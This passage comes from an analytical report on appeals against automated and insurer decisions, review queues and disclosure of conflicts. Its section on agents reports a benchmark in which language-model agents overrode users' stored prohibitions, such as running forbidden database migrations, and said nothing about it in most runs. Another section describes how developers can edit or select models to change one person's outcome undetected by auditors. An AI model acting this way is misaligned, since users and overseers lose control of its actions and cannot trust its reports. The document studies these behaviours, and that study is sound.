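The evidence from Appeals Centre Europe is less consistent. In an interview with the Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna, *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc*, the Centre's representative said that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions in the previous year. But the Centre knows of only a handful that platforms have carried out among its more than 1,000 decisions on the three organisations' complaints. These statements could both be true, because they cover different cases and platforms do not consistently tell the Centre what they have done. If a platform did follow half of the decisions against it, a user with a 59% chance of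 winning would have about a 30% chance of getting her post back.

A default decision is worth even less. The platform loses the case and owes the fee, but it does not have to restore anything, so it risks little by withholding the content. Eder and colleagues argue that clear reasons in a user's favour can encourage her to go to court, which can make a binding order, and that clear reasons against her can spare her the cost of a hopeless case. A default decision does not discuss her post, so it does not help her decide whether to go to court.

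Escalation can still get some users a remedy before anyone rules on the case. User Rights begins a case by sending the user's explanation to the platform and inviting it to reconsider. The platform reversed itself at this stage in more than a third of completed cases, though the share was over half at one platform and about 2% at another. These users no longer needed a final decision, which would not have been binding.

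Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, defends non-binding decisions on other grounds. He argues that platforms must engage with the outside bodies in good faith, and that regulators can use patterns across many decisions to see where moderation is failing. He acknowledges that the offending content is still online in the vast majority of the three organisations' cases. Future users may benefit if a regulator acts on such a pattern, but it gives no remedy to the person who brought the dispute.

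### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

If reviewers overturn 59% of the decisions they examine, it does not follow that 59% of all decisions are wrong. People choose whether to appeal, and those with a good case are usually more likely to do so. Suppose that in one month half of the wrongly suspended claimants in the invented agency appeal, along with a small share of the rest:

| | Wrongly suspended | Rightly suspended | Total |
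|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Do not appeal | 500 | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

If the reviewers make no mistakes, they reverse 500 of the 1,000 appealed suspensions, an overturn rate of 50%. The error rate is 10%, because 1,000 of the 10,000 suspensions were wrong. The other 500 wrong suspensions remain in force because the people affected did not appeal.

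The general relation is simple. Let e be the error rate, w the share of wrongly suspended people who appeal, and r the share of rightly suspended people who appeal. With accurate reviewers,

overturn rate = ew / (ew + (1 − e)r)

With e = 0.1, w = 0.5 and r ≈ 0.056, the overturn rate is 0.5. It equals the error rate only if the wrongly and rightly suspended are equally likely to appeal. Here the wrongly suspended are nine times as likely to appeal, so the odds that a suspension was wrong are 1:9 among all suspensions but 1:1 among those appealed.

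The agency cannot calculate the error rate from its appeals, because it does not know w or r. Suppose instead that 5,000 of the 10,000 suspensions were wrong, and that one in ten people appealed among both the wrongly and the rightly suspended. The agency would again receive 1,000 appeals and reverse 500, but 4,500 wrong suspensions would remain instead of 500.

The agency could tell the two situations apart with the random check of 250 suspensions described earlier. It would expect to find about 25 wrong suspensions in the first situation and about 125 in the second.

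### Denials and appeals in Medicare Advantage

American health insurance offers a way to test this reasoning, because auditors have checked randomly selected denials. Medicare is the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicare Advantage is the version run by private insurers. Doctors must often get the insurer's approval before a treatment, which is called prior authorization. Insurers use AI to help review some requests, but the published figures do not separate denials by software from denials by staff.

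In 2024, the latest year with full counts, Medicare Advantage insurers denied 4.1 million of 52.8 million prior authorization requests in full or in part, or 7.7%, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, or about 470,000. Insurers reversed 80.7% of those at least partly, or about 380,000.

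The appeal figures alone are compatible with very different error rates. Assuming every reversal corrected a real error, about 9% of denials were wrong if all the others were right, and about 98% were wrong if everyone who did not appeal also had a good case.

The US health department inspector general's report *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued in June 2019. It found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules and should normally have been approved. In the same year, insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials that people appealed, about six times the error rate in the audit sample.

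Most of the wrong denials probably stayed in force. Insurers reversed about 3 in every 100 of the sampled denials, according to Advisory Board (2022), a health care research firm. Even if every reversal corrected an error, about 10 in every 100 denials were wrong and stayed in force. KFF's figures for all of 2019 imply more reversals, about 6 in every 100 denials, which would still leave about 7 in every 100 wrongly denied.

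The way patients and doctors select which denials to appeal may not explain the whole gap. People appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019. For selection alone to turn an error rate of 13% into an overturn rate of 80%, about 46% of wrongly denied patients must have appealed, but fewer than 2% of those rightly denied. Doctors can often tell which cases are strong, so some selection is plausible, but selection this sharp seems less likely. Insurers might also reverse a denial for at least two other reasons.

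One explanation for reversals is new paperwork. In Connole (2026), *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*, the insurers' trade body, America's Health Insurance Plans, objects that reversals often follow when a doctor's office supplies information missing from the original request. The first decision may have been reasonable given the file the insurer had, just as Ruth's suspension was reasonable given the payroll record. But this does not excuse every denial for missing documents, because the 2019 auditors found cases in which insurers asked for more documentation although the existing medical records were sufficient.

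The other is the cost of defending a denial. If an insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and a defeat there lowers the plan's public quality rating. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests that an insurer expecting few appeals might prefer to reverse those it receives. Figures from June 2024 for care after a hospital stay fit this explanation, though they do not prove it:

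| Type of facility | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals reversed | Share of all denials reversed on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Traditional Medicare pays an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital, $24,000 for inpatient rehabilitation and $16,000 for a skilled nursing facility. Insurers reversed denials most often in nursing appeals, where doing so was probably cheapest, though those denials may also have been worse decisions. The overturn rate is a poor measure of how many patients an appeals process helps. Reversals were more than twice as common in nursing appeals as in the other two groups, yet the last column shows that appeals changed a similar share of all denials in each group.

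The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* treats the 95% as a sign that insurers had refused some necessary care, and raises concern about the 82% of nursing denials that nobody appealed. Insurers also denied 40% of requests for skilled care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of those from everyone else. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher whom Connole interviewed, says older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Patients who won a reversal still waited, because an initial denial delayed post-hospital care by an average of five to six days.

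KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that large Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The reversal rate was 47% in Medicaid plans run by private insurers and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace, neither of which automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer, as Medicare Advantage does. The 2025 figures cover only six insurers and leave out urgent requests, so the fall in Medicare Advantage's reversal rate from 80.7% to 67% does not show that first decisions improved.

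Federal auditors have suggested that automatic review makes insurers look more carefully at the first appeal. Comparing Medicaid with Medicare Advantage supports this only weakly, since the two programmes cover different patients and services. UnitedHealth reversed 81% of appealed denials in its Medicaid plans without automatic review, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40% in Medicare Advantage, where review is automatic.

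Automatic referral also does not help people who never file a first appeal. In the invented agency, it would send the tribunal the 500 appeals that accurate reviewers had rightly rejected, but the 500 wrongly suspended people who did not appeal would still get no review. Yaver recommends that insurers give a reason for every reversal, such as a billing error, a change in the patient's condition or a denial that was wrong from the start. If the agency kept such records, it could tell how many of its 500 reversals came from software faults and look for the same faults in unappealed suspensions.

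## Which conflicts should be disclosed, and to whom?

Conflict disclosure means telling the claimant and the reviewer that the sources, rules or models behind a decision disagree. Some wrong suspensions begin with a disagreement that the benefits agency could have noticed before it stopped the payment, such as when two files contain different dates and the software uses one of them. Knowing about the disagreement helps the claimant challenge the right fact and the reviewer check that fact first.

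A reviewer can also have a conflict of interest, meaning a stake in the outcome, such as a job with one of the parties. More evidence can often settle a disagreement between two files, but it doesn't remove a reviewer's stake.

### Conflicts in the basis of a decision

Suppose the agency suspends a claimant called Omar because the tax office's file lists him as employed in May. The agency also holds a letter from his former employer that gives his last day as 30 April, so the two records conflict on a question of fact.

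In Ruth's case, the facts were clear, but the reviewer counted her late pay in the wrong month. Suppose he followed an old staff manual, under which pay counts in the month it arrives. Under the benefit regulations, it counts in the month the work was done, so the two rules give opposite results.

A third claimant, Dev, is self-employed. The software suspends him because a statistical model puts his risk of undeclared income above a threshold. The agency has trained 20 models that are about equally accurate, and 12 would suspend Dev while eight would not. Computer scientists call it predictive multiplicity when models with similar overall accuracy give different predictions for the same person.

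For each case, the agency could keep a conflict record like this:

| | Omar | Ruth | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Tax file; employer's letter | Regulations; staff manual | 20 similar models |
| Content of each | Employed in May; left on 30 April | Pay counts in January; pay counts in March | 12 suspend; 8 pay |
| Which prevailed | Tax file | Staff manual | The model in use, which suspends |
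| Under what rule | Official files outrank letters | None | The agency chose this model in advance |
| Who can revisit it | Any reviewer | Legal specialist | A reviewer who can examine his accounts |

The entry "None" in Ruth's column would be enough to alert a reviewer, because no rule puts a staff manual above the regulations.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps similar records when one worker hands an unfinished task to another. The system compares a computer log with the departing worker's notes, labels each fact with its source, and keeps both values when they conflict. A later event replaces an earlier one, so "needs medicine" followed by "received medicine" does not count as a conflict. The researchers tested the system on 13 unfinished tasks from a computer game with a map loosely modelled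 on a hospital floor. Its reports contained substantially less misinformation than those a language model wrote directly from the same log and notes.

Nobody used the reports to continue the tasks, so the study doesn't show that the reports helped a successor. They also left out the source labels the system had stored. A benefits agency could make the same mistake if it kept a full conflict record in its database but sent Omar a notice that mentioned only the tax file.

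### When equally accurate models disagree

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, measure the disagreement about one person with a conflict ratio. If R is a set of models with comparable accuracy, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of models that give person x each of the two possible results, then

conflict ratio = min(n₁, n₀) / |R|

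The ratio is 0 if all the models agree and 0.5 if they split evenly. For Dev it is 8/20, or 0.4.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this ratio bears directly on an appeal. If Dev's true features warrant the suspension, eight of the 20 models are wrong about him, and if they don't, 12 are. Either way, at least 40% of the models are wrong, so an agency that picked one at random had at least a 40% chance of picking a wrong one. The argument assumes that Dev's data are accurate and that the agency has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. It doesn't establish whether Dev has undeclared income.

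A low ratio is less informative. All 20 models would agree about Omar if they all used the wrong employment date. Frohnapfel and colleagues also warn that models may agree because the developer did not vary them enough. In one experiment, they built artificial data in which half of the cases had a true conflict ratio of 0.5. Ten thousand models trained on the same 8,000 examples missed much of this conflict, but 200 models trained on random resamples of the data came close to the true ratios. An agency could therefore run a useful test with a few hundred models.

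It would still have to decide which models count as equally accurate. In that experiment and another on American employment data, Frohnapfel and colleagues accepted models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, which scored about 78%. An agency could reasonably object that a model with 68% accuracy is worse and that its disagreement proves little.

Frohnapfel and colleagues want the supplier of a high-risk system to give the organisations using it a tool for calculating each person's ratio, and they want those organisations to involve a human in high-conflict cases. They find support in the EU's AI Act, which requires suppliers to document accuracy for "specific persons", but they acknowledge that their advice to the organisations goes beyond the Act. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a supplier could argue that figures for groups are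 enough. Freiesleben and colleagues would also tell the affected person how far the models disagree.

Dev's reviewer needs the individual scores as well as the ratio. If the threshold is 0.5 and all 20 scores fall between 0.45 and 0.55, every model rates Dev as a borderline case. If the scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, the models produce very different results from the same features, and the reviewer should rely on Dev's accounts instead.

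### Choosing a model to get a result

A model that disagrees with a decision is weak evidence against it if someone searched for a model that would disagree. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that a developer can change a model's decision about one person without changing its other tested predictions. In many models, the score for person x depends on θ·φ(x), where θ is a list of adjustable numbers and φ(x) determines how much each one counts for that person. To reverse Dev's result, the developer needs a change Δ to θ for which Δ·φ(x) is nonzero for Dev and zero for everyone else in the test data. Such a change always exists if the vectors φ(x) are linearly independent, which in practice requires a large enough model.

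The researchers tried this on four standard data sets covering credit, income and rearrest. They could reverse the decision about every person in the validation data except one, and a standard measure of prediction error stayed within 1% of the original model's. They call this *hard* manipulation. In *soft* manipulation, the developer trains many ordinary models and keeps one that gives the desired result. This has smaller effects but is harder to detect:

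| What the auditor receives | Developer edited the model | Developer selected the model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also permission to query the model | Not detected | Not detected |
| Also the training data and code | Detected | Not detected |
| Also a plan for choosing the model, registered in advance | Detected | Detected |

These entries are based on reasoning about what each kind of access reveals and on the assumption that developers will give vague descriptions but will not risk the penalties for outright lies.

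Both sides of an appeal could exploit this, the agency by choosing a model that suspends Dev and his lawyer by searching for one that clears him. A reviewer can therefore learn almost nothing from a single dissenting model, but can learn from the share of dissenting models in a random sample. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore want the sample drawn without regard to the person's own features. An outsider can confirm that the agency did this only if it registered its method before deciding the case.

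### Agents that settle conflicts silently

A language-model agent, which can act through software tools as well as write text, can resolve a conflict between two instructions by following one and not mentioning the other. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested how often this happens. Each of 52 scenarios combined a stored note about the user with a contradictory procedure from the developer. In one, the note forbade database migrations without the user's approval, while the procedure required an immediate migration if the software found a mismatch. Normally nothing told the agent which instruction took priority.

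Pandey tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, in 1,383 completed runs. The agent disclosed nothing about the conflict in 89% of runs, named it in 5.1%, and stopped to ask the user in 5.9%. In 98.8% of the 887 runs where the agent acted through a tool, it produced no text.

Neither the user's instructions nor the developer's procedure consistently prevailed. When the user had forbidden an action that the procedure required, Llama-3.3-70B took the action in 97% of runs and GPT-OSS-20B in 28%. When Pandey added a sentence giving the procedure absolute precedence, GPT-OSS-20B's rate rose to 90%. Among that model's runs that produced text, the number in which it stopped to ask fell from 31 of 79 to 11 of 53. A precedence rule can therefore settle a conflict while making it harder to notice.

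In the benefits agency, a claimant's file might contain a note to phone before any suspension because he is in hospital, while the standard procedure is to suspend at once. If an agent followed the procedure without disclosing the conflict, the log would show only the suspension, and a reviewer would have no sign that the agent had overridden the note.

The benchmark is a poor guide to how often this would happen in practice. The models are small by current standards, and Pandey did not test the leading commercial ones. He wrote and checked all the scenarios himself, and made the contradictions sharper than they would usually be in real files. Each test was a single exchange, so an agent had no chance to mention the conflict in a later report. The keyword rule used to identify disclosures could miss unusual wording, so the true rate of silence in these runs was at most 89%.

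Pandey recommends that separate software compare the sources before the agent acts. The agency could record any conflicts at that point, without relying on the agent to report them.

### Sending a conflict to someone who can settle it

*Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) proposes a way to choose the next step when automated moderators disagree about a post. The method instructs five copies of a language model to judge the post from different perspectives, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. Each copy decides whether to keep or remove the post and gives its reasons. Software then measures how similar the reasons are and checks whether enough copies reached the same decision.

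If the copies describe a post in similar terms but disagree about removing it, they probably weigh values differently, and more information is unlikely to help. If they describe it differently, they may be missing context. The table shows the step that follows from each pattern, with results from a test on 600 posts that human raters had also judged:

| Reasons | Decisions | Next step | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
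|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Same | Decide | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Same | Decide, and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Different | Different | Seek context | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Escalate to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

Other rules can override these steps. High-risk and legally sensitive posts go to a human even if the copies agree. The system can decide a low-risk post automatically if escalating it would cost too much.

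Human raters disagreed more about the posts that divided the copies, as Wawer and Chudziak expected. But human disagreement differed by only 0.03 between the two groups of disputed posts, which gives little support for seeking context in one and escalating the other. It was also quite high for the posts that the system would decide without keeping different explanations, though there were only 24. When the researchers used the categories to find the posts that most divided people, they caught about 85% of them, but about 60% of the posts they flagged were false alarms. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 posts from the same collection, where the pattern of disagreement predicted human disagreement better than the amount of disagreement alone. Neither result shows that this routing leads to better decisions.

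*Venire* (Koshy, 2024) describes a system trained on moderation logs to predict which cases human moderators will disagree about, and to send those cases to several people. Moderators who tried it on real cases resolved difficult ones more confidently, though their confident decisions could still be wrong.

The distinction between missing context and different standards is still useful in the benefits agency. A reviewer can settle Omar's case by asking the employer for a final payslip. Ruth's case needs a legal specialist, because two reviewers could agree on every fact in it and still apply different rules.

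*A decision-support system applied to Law* (Bouche-Pillon, Zarate and colleagues, 2026) describes software designed for conflicts like Ruth's. It helps police and other law enforcement agencies check whether they may process or share personal data. The software classes each rule as a permission, a prohibition, an obligation or a freedom not to act. It first applies known exceptions, such as one that allows the processing of sensitive data under strict conditions despite a general ban. If one remaining rule permits an action and another prohibits it, the software shows both to the user, who chooses which should prevail. It adds that choice as a temporary rule and sends it to an expert for validation. Bouche-Pillon and colleagues expect most contradictions to come from wrongly encoded rules or missing exceptions, which an expert can correct for all later cases.

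An official uses this system, so the person affected by the choice doesn't make it and may not hear about it. If a benefits official chose the staff manual, Ruth would lose her payment, and others with late pay might lose theirs before the expert replied. The agency could avoid this by continuing to pay until the expert decides. It should also tell Ruth which two rules conflict, since she has the most reason to argue for the regulations.

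### Reviewers with a stake in the outcome

Suppose the official who approved Ruth's suspension also reviews her appeal. He would have to admit his own mistake to reverse the suspension. The agency could disclose this conflict and let Ruth ask for someone else, but she may not realise that she should. It is simpler for the official to recuse himself (step aside), as *Goldberg v. Kelly* requires in American welfare cases, and for a colleague to take the case.

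Recusal doesn't work if every available reviewer has the same stake. If the agency's managers have to meet a savings target and also decide reviewers' promotions, Ruth's new reviewer is under the same pressure as the first. Ruth then needs a reviewer from a separate body with its own budget and staff, such as the tribunal.

A separate body can also depend on one of the parties for money. Appeals Centre Europe started with a one-time grant from the Oversight Board Trust, which Meta finances, and it now rules on disputes about Meta's decisions. Disclosing the grant is useful because outsiders can compare the Centre's rulings on Meta with its rulings on other platforms. If the Centre relied on a grant that Meta could withdraw each year, disclosure would not be enough, and the Centre would need funding that Meta did not control.

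Payment by result creates a more direct stake. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a man tried by a village mayor who earned a fee only if he convicted. The Digital Services Act similarly forbids out-of-court dispute bodies from linking their members' pay to the outcome. But the bodies themselves have an interest in attracting cases. Users choose which body to approach, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins, so a body known for favouring users could earn more.

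A fixed fee per case favours neither side, but it rewards reviewers for rushing. If the benefits agency paid €30 for each appeal, a reviewer who spent an hour on every case would earn €30 an hour, while one who spent ten minutes would earn €180 an hour. Telling the person appealing about the fee would not make the reviewer spend longer on the case. The agency could instead pay reviewers by the hour and have someone else recheck a random sample of their decisions.

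Disclosure can make a conflict of interest worse. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some of the advisers earned more if the estimate was high. These advisers inflated their advice more when the incentive was disclosed than when it was secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate. A claimant is in a weaker position because she can't discount a ruling at all. Disclosure protects her only if she can use it to get another reviewer or challenge the result.

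### Confusion, gaming and extra appeals

A notice telling Dev that he would have been paid under eight of 20 models could easily mislead him into thinking he has a 40% chance of winning, which the ratio doesn't measure. The agency could instead tell him that its models gave different results for his case, that a person will check it, and that he can send his accounts. The reviewer would receive the ratio and the scores, and Dev could have them on request. Freiesleben and colleagues and Frohnapfel and colleagues support their proposals with proofs and computer experiments rather than trials of such notices, so it is unclear how many people would misunderstand the notices.

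The agency can also avoid confusion by leaving out conflicts that could not change the result. If Omar had earned too much in April to qualify in May, his exact leaving date would not matter, and disclosing the conflict about it would encourage a pointless dispute.

Disclosure could also help people deceive the agency. Freiesleben and colleagues want affected people to be able to enter different values into the model and see what it would have decided. A dishonest claimant could use this to find the highest income that avoids suspension and then declare that amount. Limiting queries would help, but checking declarations against other records would help more. Someone might also deliberately submit contradictory documents to force a review. The case for secrecy is much weaker when two rules conflict, because a claimant who learns that the regulations override the manual can only use that knowledge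 to claim what the law already gives her.

Disclosure would probably lead to more appeals. Suppose it brings the benefits agency 200 more each month, raising its review load from 1,000 to 1,200 hours out of the 1,250 available. If 100 of the new appellants were wrongly suspended, each correction would take two hours of review. If only ten were, each would take 20 hours, and the agency would spend most of its spare capacity correcting ten errors. There is reason to expect some benefit, because 500 wrongly suspended people currently don't appeal, but the agency would have to record the results to know how much.

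It could avoid many of these appeals by showing the conflict to an official before suspending anyone. If a ten-minute call to an employer could settle each of 200 cases like Omar's, the calls would take about 33 hours, compared with 200 hours for the appeals. Conflicts between rules could take even less time to resolve. If 40 people a month lost payments because of late pay, a legal specialist could prevent 40 appeals every month by spending one day correcting the manual.

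## When does a review queue stop working?

Disclosing more conflicts could bring the invented benefits agency 200 extra appeals a month, and its reviewers would still have time for all of them. They would run out of time if each appeal took much longer, even if the number stayed the same. A review queue can keep up only if

number of appeals × reviewer time for each ≤ reviewer time available

or V × L ≤ C, as Naito writes it in *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on human review of AI-written submissions. The agency's load is 1,000 hours a month against a capacity of 1,250. If the time for each appeal rises from 60 to 90 minutes, the load becomes 1,500 hours. Reviewers can then finish only about 833 appeals a month, and the backlog grows by about 167 every month.

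After five months, the backlog equals a month's work, and the agency starts to miss its 30-day limit for internal reviews. After a year, 2,000 appeals are waiting, and new appellants wait about ten weeks. Because the agency keeps paying claimants during an internal review, the delay costs it money and gives claimants a reason to file even hopeless appeals.

The agency could prevent the backlog by giving each appeal 75 minutes instead of the 90 it needs. It would then meet its deadlines, but its reviewers would probably make more mistakes.

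### Why delay starts before the limit

Appeals don't arrive evenly, and reviewers can't save spare hours from a quiet week for a busy one, so they fall behind in busy weeks. Suppose a busy week leaves a backlog of 100 appeals, and reviewers can handle 1,250 a month. If 1,000 new appeals arrive each month, they can clear the backlog in about 12 days. If 1,240 arrive, they can clear only ten of the waiting appeals a month, so the backlog would take ten months.

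In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average time from filing to decision is

1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of appeals the team can review in a month and λ is the number that arrive. The model assumes that appeals arrive at random, that most are short and a few are long, and that the whole team works like one very fast reviewer.

| Appeals per month | Share of time reviewers are busy | Average time from filing to decision |
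|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 0.12 days |
| 1,200 | 96% | 0.6 days |
| 1,240 | 99.2% | 3 days |
| 1,249 | 99.9% | 30 days |
| 1,250 or more | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 1,000 to 1,240 appeals increases the load by 24% and multiplies the average time by 25. The times are unrealistically short, since no reviewer can finish an hour's work in a few minutes and appeals often arrive together, for example after the agency sends a batch of notices. They are also long-run averages, which a queue close to its limit may take years to reach. A more realistic model would still show delay rising steeply near the limit, so an agency that keeps its reviewers busy 99% of the time has almost no spare capacity for a month with more appeals than usual.

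### How a few long cases delay everyone

The average review time can stay the same while the wait gets longer. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before work on a case begins:

wait = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, m is the average review time, and c² measures how much review times vary (their variance divided by the square of their average). If c² = 1, adding m to this wait gives the simpler formula, 1/(μ − λ).

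If all 1,000 appeals take exactly an hour, c² is 0. Suppose instead that 990 of them take 48 minutes and the other ten take 20.8 hours each. The average is still an hour and reviewers are still busy 80% of the time, but 1 + c² rises from 1 to about 5, so the average wait is about five times as long. Most of the people waiting have simple cases but are behind a long one.

Bartolucci and Vivo use the formula to examine what happens when AI drafts the work and a person checks it. In their example, manual work takes an hour on average and varies little. With AI, the person spends half an hour checking each draft, but 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and later causes extra work. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes, but cases wait longer than before unless the manual team was busy more than about 76% of the time. By the same formula, a team that was busy 80% of the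 time would shorten its waits by less than a tenth, while one that was busy 99.2% of the time would shorten them by more than 90%.

AI assistance could also help an overloaded team keep up with its appeals, if it saves enough time after corrections. When appeals take the benefits agency 90 minutes each, it is 250 hours short every month. If an AI-assisted review took 60 minutes, including later corrections, the agency would have to use it for more than half of its appeals to stop the backlog growing. These results come from a theoretical model, so an agency that wanted to apply them would have to record how long its AI-assisted cases take, including time spent on any that come back.

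### When growth outruns hiring

Naito proves that hiring at a steady pace cannot keep up indefinitely with a load that grows by a fixed percentage each year. Let the load start at W₀ and grow at a compound rate g, so that after t years it is W₀(1 + g)ᵗ. Let capacity start at C₀ and grow by the same amount, aC₀, every year. The initial slack is s = C₀/W₀, which is 1.25 in the benefits agency. Load reaches capacity when

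(1 + g)ᵗ = s(1 + at)

or, in logarithms,

t ln(1 + g) = ln s + ln(1 + at)

The left side starts at zero, and the right side starts above zero because the agency has some slack. The left side then rises in a straight line while the right side rises more and more slowly, so the left must eventually overtake the right, however large s and a are.

With no hiring, a = 0 and t = ln s / ln(1 + g). The agency would run out of capacity after about ten months if its load grew by 30% a year. Doubling its capacity at the outset would add 2.6 years (ln 2 / ln 1.3). If instead it added 375 hours of monthly capacity every year, 30% of its current capacity, it would run out after about 3.7 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in load would add only 11.4 years. Slower growth helps more, because g is in the denominator. Halving the growth rate to 15% would nearly double the agency's remaining time. Naito therefore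 proposes a scheme to limit how much work enters review.

The proof depends on capacity growing in a straight line. If the agency could enlarge its staff by 30% every year, it would never run out of capacity, but after ten years it would need almost 14 times as many reviewers. The load might also not keep growing by a fixed percentage. If appeals are rising because people have started using chatbots, growth could slow once most people use them, and the agency could handle a one-time jump by hiring. Naito makes a similar distinction about scientists, who produced between 24% and 89% more papers after adopting language models. These were one-time increases, so Naito had to assume how quickly adoption would spread to convert them into annual rates.

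If each person can appeal only once, appeals also have a ceiling of 10,000 a month, the number of people the agency suspends. This ceiling is too high to prevent the overload. At 30% growth, appeals would reach it after almost nine years, when the agency would need eight times its present capacity.

Naito calls the capacity condition an "uncalibrated hypothesis", and nobody has measured how fast the review time for each submission is growing. The 30% rate is an illustration. An agency can't tell from the proof alone when it will be overloaded, because that depends on growth rates it would have to measure.

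### Tribunals with growing backlogs

Two British tribunals are receiving far more cases than they close. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) gives official counts for April to June 2026, with changes from a year earlier:

| | Benefit and child support appeals | Individual employment claims |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 46,000 (up 55%) | 14,000 (up 28%) |
| Closed | 31,000 (up 9%) | 6,100 (down 6%) |
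| Open at the end of June | 129,000 (up 63%) | 70,000 (up 51%) |

Even if no new cases arrived, the benefits tribunal would need about a year to clear its backlog at that quarter's pace, and the employment tribunal would need almost three years. The open counts may be slightly too high, because officials suspect that they wrongly include about 5,000 benefit cases and 3% of employment claims.

The bulletin's commentary on these figures does not attribute the increases to AI. Benefit appeals were fairly stable from spring 2022 until September 2025, almost three years after the release of ChatGPT. They were also at a similar level in 2019, before such chatbots existed. Part of the employment backlog exists because the tribunal closed fewer claims.

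Claimants won 60% of the benefit appeals that the tribunal decided at a hearing, the same share as a year earlier. That share should eventually fall if chatbots have filled the queue with worthless appeals. It is too early to tell, because the average case took the tribunal 37 weeks to close, so many of these cases were filed before the recent surge.

Earlier stages of legal disputes have also become busier. Individual workplace disputes sent to conciliation rose by 40% between July 2023 and September 2025, according to Acas' *Early conciliation and employment tribunal data for England, Scotland, and Wales*. County court claims rose by 30% between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2025, according to *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE. The charity notes that ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but also that claims were relatively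 low that quarter, which makes the later rise look larger.

### Information requests

Anyone in Britain can make a freedom of information (FOI) request for records held by a public body. These requests can overload an office just as appeals can, because staff have to read each one and answer it by a legal deadline. *Asking for more*, a commentary, reports that government departments received 46,545 requests in 2025, 21% more than the year before, and gives AI as a probable cause. Central government as a whole received a record 23,547 requests between April and June 2025, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2025).

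The total then fell to 20,592 in the first quarter of 2026, 10% less than a year earlier, according to *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026). Chatbots had little to do with most of the earlier growth and later fall in requests to the National Archives, one large recipient. The Ministry of Defence had been sending it millions of old service records, and requests to the Archives had roughly quadrupled between 2022 and 2025. Without the Archives, the 2026 total would have risen by about 1%. Central government also answered 89% of requests on time, up from 76%, so it was coping better on this measure.

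Growth elsewhere may also have several causes. mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026) reports that Scotland's information commissioner attributed record numbers of requests to a number of factors. Lawyers writing in *Local Government Lawyer* suspect a link with AI but say nobody knows what proportion of requests people write with it.

### How much of the growth comes from chatbots?

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026), the widest search for AI-related surges, found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions in which officials or a reputable outside source had linked a change in demand to AI. Officials made the link in 58 of them. Some German social courts, for example, attributed much of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims, and some of the letters they received were more than 4,000 pages long.

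About 90% of the 84 cases involved longer or more complex submissions, and 60% involved a higher number of submissions. If this pattern is typical, the time each submission takes to review may be a bigger problem than the number of submissions. But the pattern could also arise because staff can recognise a chatbot's style more easily than they can explain a rise in numbers. Schmitz and colleagues included a case only if someone had already blamed AI, so they do not claim to know how common such surges are or how much AI contributed. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

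A better test would be to look for AI-written text in the submissions. *Generative complaints*, which reports rising numbers at a dozen British complaints bodies, mentions an American study that found signs of such text in 18% of complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. That figure indicates how many people use AI, but not how many complaints AI has added, because some of those people would have complained anyway. None of the British bodies appears to have formally analysed AI's role, and *Generative complaints* calls the evidence for it "circumstantial and anecdotal".

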